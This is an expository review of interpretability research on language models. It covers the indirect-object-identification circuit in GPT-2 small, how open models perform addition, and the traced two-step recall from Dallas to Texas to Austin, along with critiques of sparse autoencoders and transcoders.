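A larger gap is that the account does not explain what the MLPs do. The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the experiments left the MLPs running. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the task depends on them.

### Testing the 26 heads

Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average gave a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. (Unlike the formula used by Marks and colleagues, this measure of faithfulness doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model.) But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone doesn't justify including the other 13.

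Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness that is stricter than ablating the circuit once. If C is the circuit, M the model and F the average logit difference, then for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage to both. A large gap suggests that the model has redundant parts that the circuit leaves out.

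There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers first tried removing random sets and whole classes. The 26-head circuit did well on these tests, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. They then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit is clearly incomplete, but the missing parts are unknown.

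The last criterion, *minimality*, is that every head is needed. A head meets it if removing that head changes the circuit's score once some set of other heads has been removed. For example, the circuit scores 1.01 without the three S-inhibition heads other than 8.10, and 0.24 when 8.10 is removed too. Every head passed, but some changed the score by little more than 1% of the model's logit difference.

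Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The error rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, so extra text alone didn't cause the errors. This is a success for the account, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of the trick without it. The result also shows a limit of the three-step procedure. Taken literally, the procedure would drop both names and have nothing to output, yet the model was still right about three-quarters of the time.

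### Backup heads

Ablating the three name movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects on the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads in the later layers started to contribute more, and Wang and colleagues called eight of these backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The rest behaved in other ways, such as attending equally to both names.

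This makes ablation results misleading. An analyst who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Ablating a backup head while the name movers are working may also have almost no effect, even though the head can do much of their job. Path patching to the logits avoids underestimating the name movers because it doesn't let later heads respond to the change. But it measures what a head contributes while everything else works normally, which doesn't predict what the model would do without the head.

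Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. Work on the negative heads provides some evidence that dropout is not the whole cause.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reliably lower the logit of the right answer. Removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, higher than the full model's. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

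McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same to "Mary" on IOI prompts, because the name movers already predict "Mary" and the name is in the prompt. "Mary" is the right answer there, so the head hurts the prediction, but it improves the model's predictions on web text overall.

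The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the head's output-value matrix and found that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten the head suppresses most when attending to it. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's whole direct contribution. They concluded that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

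Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair. If the name movers are ablated, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers stop. The signal that causes this change is only partly understood. Removing the direction that predicts "Mary" from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so the signal must be mostly elsewhere in that output.

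McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained without dropout. At least this part of self-repair can therefore arise without dropout.

### Reuse in another task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a model uses the IOI heads for other tasks. If every task had its own circuit, explaining a model would take as many circuits as there are tasks. They first found a similar IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, the one active negative head in this circuit helps the model, because it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that wrong name.

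Their second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The model again has to pick out one of several words in the prompt and copy it. Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. The main difference was that three "content gatherer" heads replaced the inhibition heads and passed the name movers information about which object the question was about. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give.

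GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right, and its wrong answers are always one of the other two colours. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the name movers attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

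This intervention is good evidence that inhibition and copying form a reusable unit, which works on quite different text if it gets the right input. It did not teach the model to answer the questions, though, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Both tasks also need such a unit, and Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit.

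### Training and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same mechanism in checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which were trained on 300 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size, at about the time the models learned the task or just before.

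Some heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion, but the model continued to perform the task. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each stage depended on the one before it. These scores stayed fairly steady through training and were generally above 50%. More than 70% of performance came through the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

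There were some differences between models. The smallest model in this comparison had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name. In the Pythia models, copy suppression heads help with the task. By the time these heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads suppress the one that appears more often, which is the wrong answer.

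An analyst who learns the algorithm from one checkpoint can therefore expect it to hold at later ones, but can't assume that the same heads still carry it out. The evidence for consistency across model sizes is limited because all the models shared a design and training data. Tigges and colleagues also scored heads with tests for classes of head known from earlier work, and such tests are better at confirming a familiar algorithm than at revealing a new one. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show less consistency.

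### Different prompts, different mechanisms

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over both orders of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every head in a trace, they looked for the contributions from earlier components, which they call *signals*, that made it attend where it did, and removed the most important ones until its attention fell below a threshold. The same head can receive different signals on different prompts, which a list of heads would not show.

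GPT-2 small's circuits split clearly into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name. The wording of the template made little difference, though it mattered more in Pythia-160M. The main name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9.9, received very different signals in the two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. This can't work for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the first item. There the model relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check.

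In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, which suggests that some signals are language-specific.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the task, such as adding a third person, using the passive voice or replacing the names with letters. They used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on a related variant. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits worked in only one direction, and one pair worked in neither. The larger Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did only slightly better: one of seven pairs worked in both directions in Llama, and two in Qwen.

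A high faithfulness score would not have revealed this. When Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in one set of prompts, the method returned a single circuit that was about as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Most of its connections came from one or the other of those separate circuits. A circuit with high average faithfulness over many IOI prompts may likewise combine several mechanisms that each handle only some of the prompts.

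## How open language models add two numbers

The model has to compute the answer to "18 + 4 =" because, unlike the answer in the sentence about Mary and John, it isn't in the prompt for attention heads to copy. Most of that computation happens in the MLPs, which the 26-head account of GPT-2 small didn't explain.

Two groups of researchers have studied how language models add and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models follow an algorithm that adds numbers by turning them like the hands of a clock. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than an algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni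 and Tegmark also studied Llama-3.1-8B, while Nikankin and colleagues also studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. All these models represent each whole number up to some limit as a single token, so they must produce the entire answer to a small sum in one step.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for different numbers. For numbers below 100, one direction grew roughly in proportion to the number. Other directions rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so that 3, 13 and 23 looked alike in some respects. They proposed that the vector for a number a is approximately

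h(a) = C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The matrix C, fitted by regression, maps these nine values (the number a and four cosine and sine pairs) to a vector as wide as the residual stream. Each pair gives the position of a on one of four circles. Plotting one circle horizontally, with a as the height, gives a helix. The fit includes a period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

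To add two numbers on a dial, add their angles. Here is 18 + 4:

| Period of the dial | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | It is about 22, or about 122 |

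The linear term rules out 122. On the last dial, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° could turn 22 into anything from 19 to 25. Only 22 in that range ends in 2, so the faster dials correct for noise in the slower one. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along a straight line instead, using the line that best fitted GPT-J's own number vectors. The fit was almost perfect, but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

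They tested the helix by activation patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the right number's vector or an approximation of it. At the best layer, the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21 (86% as much), the nine directions along which the vectors vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

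In GPT-J, the calculation then goes roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 read this helix and raise the logits of matching answers.

When the researchers replaced all but 4,587 of the model's neurons, about 1% of the total, with their average values, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted formulas made of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

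The second step is the least understood. Adding the vectors of two numbers doesn't add their angles. On the period-10 dial, the cosines of 18 and 4 are 0.31 and −0.81, which add up to −0.50, but the cosine of 22 is 0.31. The correct rule is

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

which requires multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the MLPs use an identity like this but could not isolate the calculation. The helix for the sum also explained Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour less well than GPT-J's. They suggested that this might be because Llama has *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general nine-direction baseline even in GPT-J.

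### Adding by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300 and all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the MLPs were enough for addition, with a faithfulness of 0.97. The heads bring the operands and the operator to the final position, and MLPs from layer 16 on produce the answer. In each of these later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

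The researchers plotted each of these neurons' activations as a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed simple patterns. One neuron fired when the sum was between about 240 and 270, and its output vector favoured tokens such as "254" and "255". Another fired for operands 2 more than a multiple of 5. The researchers listed possible rules, such as "the result is in this range", "the result is even" and "the result ends in this digit". They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that fit the rule. For rules about the result, they also considered how much the neuron promoted the right answer. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

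Suppose that four such neurons vote on 18 + 4, with these rules:

- the result is between 0 and 30;
- the result is between 20 and 50;
- the result is even;
- the result ends in 2.

The answer 22 gets four votes. The numbers 12 and 32 get three each, and 21 and 23 get two each. Only 22 satisfies all four rules, though no single neuron gives that answer. The real model has far more votes, and they differ in strength.

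If this account is right, disabling a rule should do the most harm to the sums it covers. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other prompts. They also used each prompt's operands and result to predict which neurons should matter for it. Zeroing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic.

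This is good evidence that the neurons matter where their rules predict, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be if each neuron did exactly what its rule describes. The faithfulness of 0.97 was measured for the circuit, not for the rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test was more demanding in this respect, because they put their formulas into the model in place of the neurons' real inputs. The heuristics account also doesn't explain how a neuron comes to fire only when the sum is even, which itself takes some arithmetic. It only partly explains mistakes, since prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, although the neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

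The two studies also tested somewhat different abilities. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100 and it was prompted to give only a number. It got 23% right with bare prompts and numbers up to 300. Its number vectors change abruptly at 100, so findings about two-digit numbers may not apply to longer ones.

### Whether the same neurons could do both

A neuron that fires when the result ends in 2 fires for one in every ten results, as it would if it read the period-10 dial and responded to one angle. An "even result" neuron fits the period-2 dial, and a neuron for a range of results could read the linear term or the period-100 dial. The voting neurons could therefore easily carry out the last step of the rotation method. Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis of GPT-J supports this. They found that the model's late neurons boosted and suppressed answers periodically, often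 with the same period that they read. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Such errors are likely under both accounts, since 12 and 32 share a last digit with 22 and tied for second in the vote.

A harder question is whether such neurons could also *produce* the sum's angles. The best evidence that they can comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on plain addition and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and only later turn 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of its activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, which has the same angle as 14 on a dial with a period of 100.

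Feucht and colleagues then looked for MLP neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors pointed largely into the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Each fires periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes mainly to the dial with the same period. The question "what time is four hours after 18:00?" requires the same sum, 18 + 4. For this question, they multiplied every neuron's output vector by its activation and added the results for each of the four shortest periods. Each total pointed to the angle for 22.

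Zeroing these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left accuracy at 86%. The period-2 cluster has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums, and zeroing both shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The neurons look like heuristics when plotted one at a time, but together they set the angles that the rotation account requires.

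The questions about months, weekdays and hours give a hint about the missing multiplication. On these questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one of their two readings mainly for one number and the second reading mainly for the other. A gated MLP multiplies the two readings, which is the kind of operation the cosine formula needs. But on plain addition, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both readings. GPT-J's MLPs also have no gates, so it must do this step in some other way.

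So the two accounts are mostly compatible, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Describing the neurons as an unordered bag misses how they work together, while the helix leaves out some of what Nikankin and colleagues found. For instance, one of their subtraction neurons fires when the result is a multiple of 8, which matches none of the four dials. Feucht and colleagues' evidence is limited to one layer of one model. When they kept only the 28 neurons, the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, possibly because they had missed neurons with longer periods. They could steer the answer by changing the angles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal.

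The helix may also matter less in other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified a 22-dimensional part of the residual stream in Gemma4-12B that controls its answers to sums. The 11 most helix-like directions in it accounted for only 23% of the control, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. How a model splits numbers into tokens may affect this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition developed circular representations when a number took several tokens, because the model then has to compute each piece as a remainder after division by 1,000. When each number was a single token, whether they did depended on the optimiser.

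### Longer sums and carrying

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, starting from the left. Juan and colleagues found that it computes more of the answer than it needs for the digit it is about to write. They took pairs of two-digit answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of the activations that doesn't affect the current digit. The model still wrote the same first digit, but in 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the other answer.

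Writing the answer from left to right makes carrying difficult, because the first digit can depend on a carry from the far right. The dials handle the carry in 18 + 4 without a separate step, but it's not clear that this works for longer numbers. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with its first two digits from 578 and its last from 773. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps worked on 51% of addition prompts for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these groups, since they found a parity neuron in the units group and a "900 to 999" neuron in the hundreds group.

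The groups don't pass on carries, however. When Baeumel and colleagues took the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, the model mostly moved towards 572 rather than 582, changing the last digit without raising the tens digit. Some other part of the model must handle the carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate carries on a continuous scale. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The unrounded carry into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. If the model's estimate is noisy, it should make off-by-one errors mainly when the unrounded carry is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B on sums of three 10-digit numbers, and the model's final-layer activations varied smoothly with the unrounded carry. They could also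 correct many errors by decoding the column sum and the carry separately and checking that they agreed. These results show that the model contains this information, but they show less about how the model computes it.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading closed models of 2025 on long sums and found two main types of error. In one, the model shifts a number into the wrong columns. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These two types together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors are consistent with a noisy threshold, but outsiders can't check the mechanism without the weights.

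The next test is to change a carry inside a model and see whether the right digit changes. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this in Olmo-3-7B as it wrote out its working. Simple classifiers could read carries from the activations. Dalton then swapped activations between sums with opposite carries, chosen so that the swap should change only one digit of the answer. Direct patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Swapping only a learned part of the activations worked 12.5% of the time in the final model. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, but also points out that nobody has found a circuit that changes a digit and updates the carry correctly. This is a serious gap in every account of addition, because without carrying, a long sum would just be a series of one-digit sums.

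### Whether arithmetic has its own circuits

Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium reuses most of its name-finding heads to answer questions about colours. Arithmetic seems to share much less with language tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. For each task, they used attribution to find the most important 2.5% of connections between components. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, using values from corrupted prompts rather than averages.

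Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" used similar circuits, although the two prompts share almost no vocabulary. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating it, used a different circuit. The circuits for arithmetic transferred poorly to purely linguistic tasks such as subject-verb agreement, and vice versa. So the circuits differed mainly by task, not by whether the prompt contained words or digits. This fits the finding that Llama uses the same neurons for calculations with months and for plain sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise reports that heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly keep their roles across symbols, text and code.

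Kisako and colleagues also looked for overlap between the circuits for language and arithmetic where they thought it most likely, in tasks that involve nested structure. They asked models for the first operation to perform in "6 + 2 * 5" and for the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither circuit could do the other task. The circuit for ordering operations was also not simply part of the calculation circuit, so models may not work through a formula in the order that people learn at school.

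The separation isn't complete. When circuits had a fixed size, Llama's circuit for spelling out a formula could also do some calculation. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary connections, and the effect weakened when they let circuit size vary by task. Some pairs of circuits also shared few connections but transferred fairly well, perhaps because a few shared connections account for much of what the circuits do. Kisako and colleagues used only one method of finding circuits, and their main tests covered only the first token of each answer.

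## Two-step factual recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

A good language model answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could take the same two steps within a single prediction, without writing "Texas", or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. Because the output is the same either way, researchers have looked for the Texas step inside three models, first using features learned by a second network and then using a model's own neurons.

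Earlier work had located the retrieval of single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model lost the answer, then restored one activation at a time. Restoring middle-layer MLP activations at the subject's last token did much to recover the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described a sequence in which early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to its last token, information about the question moves to the final position, and attention heads there extract the attribute that fits. Both studies worked mostly with whole layers and heads, but finding a Texas step requires examining smaller parts.

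### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the model and computes

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

The function f turns negative values into zeros. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The list z often has 32 times as many entries as h, or more, but few of them are active at once. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE's two matrices and two bias vectors, to lower

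‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ z_i.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean, so analysts label them afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. A *transcoder* uses the same two equations as an SAE but takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits. Its algorithm extends paths through the model one step at a time, keeps those with the highest attributions, and merges them into a graph.

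Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then yields a long chain of near-identical features. To shorten these chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the MLP's real output there, the CLT computes

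a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss again has two parts, the squared error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² added up over layers, and a sparsity penalty

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i), summed over all features i.

Because tanh levels off, the penalty is only slightly larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one, so it works somewhat like a count of active features. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

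Reconstruction is far from perfect. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model that the company released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a small 18-layer research model, the best figure was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the small model's MLPs with this better CLT, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. (They had left out easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80% confident.)

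### Building an attribution graph

Since a CLT is a poor substitute for the MLPs on its own, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They build an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's features plus an *error node*, which supplies the difference between the real output and the reconstruction.
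3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their saved values.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the likeliest output tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

After step 3, this rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

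A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the sum of the weights along every direct path from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets a total input of 5, with 3.5 from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from "state" features and 1 from error nodes. Features then account for 80% of that input, and the 20% from error nodes is unexplained.

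Step 5 typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so analysts group features with similar roles into *supernodes* by hand.

### The Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together promote "Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut that operates alongside the two steps, so a model can use both reasoning and memory on the same prompt.

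The graph describes the rewritten model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They grouped and labelled the features, then suppressed each group by setting its activation to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals.

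The researchers also made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and it had California features where the first graph had Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The later part of the computation evidently takes a state as its input and finds the capital. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some of them needed a stronger intervention.

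These results support the two-step account more strongly than they support the rest of the graph. The experiments held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects between groups followed automatically from the method. Lindsey and colleagues regard the changes in the model's answers as the better evidence. They also chose the Dallas prompt because it was a success, and their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

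### The same step in an open model

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments because they don't have the model's weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, released by Anthropic, for making and testing attribution graphs. They used it on Gemma-2 2B, an open-weight Google model, with a CLT of 2.5 million features, and again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin.

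In layers 16–21, the swap multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. On a reworded version of the Dallas prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The second most likely token was "San", at 11%, presumably the start of another Californian city's name. This is consistent with the California features promoting Californian places in general and other features favouring capitals. Because the multipliers are so large, the result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the state features.

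In a similar test on Neuronpedia, suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas". Such experiments take little computing power once the transcoders are trained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that tracing took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### Objections to learned dictionaries

Features from SAEs and transcoders depend on a second network (a "dictionary"), and critics doubt that its features are the ones the model uses. One problem is error nodes, which stand for the parts of a computation that the dictionary misses. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had caused the refusal. Error nodes do show how much is missing,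 though, and the swap experiments run on the real model with its errors left in, so the "Sacramento" result doesn't require a complete reconstruction. This helps less when the part of interest is itself in the errors, as it was with the scrambled request.

Dictionaries also divide concepts too finely, a problem called *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the dictionary got larger. In a related problem, *absorption*, specific features take over part of a general one, leaving it to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Supernodes work around both problems, since splitting Texas into six features matters little if analysts can suppress all six together. But the grouping depends on human judgement and is hard to apply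 consistently across many prompts. Researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels of detail, which might make grouping less necessary.

Training the same SAE twice can also give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and about 30% of the features matched between runs. They suggest treating an SAE's dictionary of features as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the definitive list of a model's concepts. On this view, a circuit is more believable if it turns up with different dictionaries.

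Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automated tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model computes anything with it. The Dallas result is also supported by the model's behavior. The model answers "Austin", and swapping its Texas features for California ones makes it name California's capital instead, neither of which would happen in a random network.

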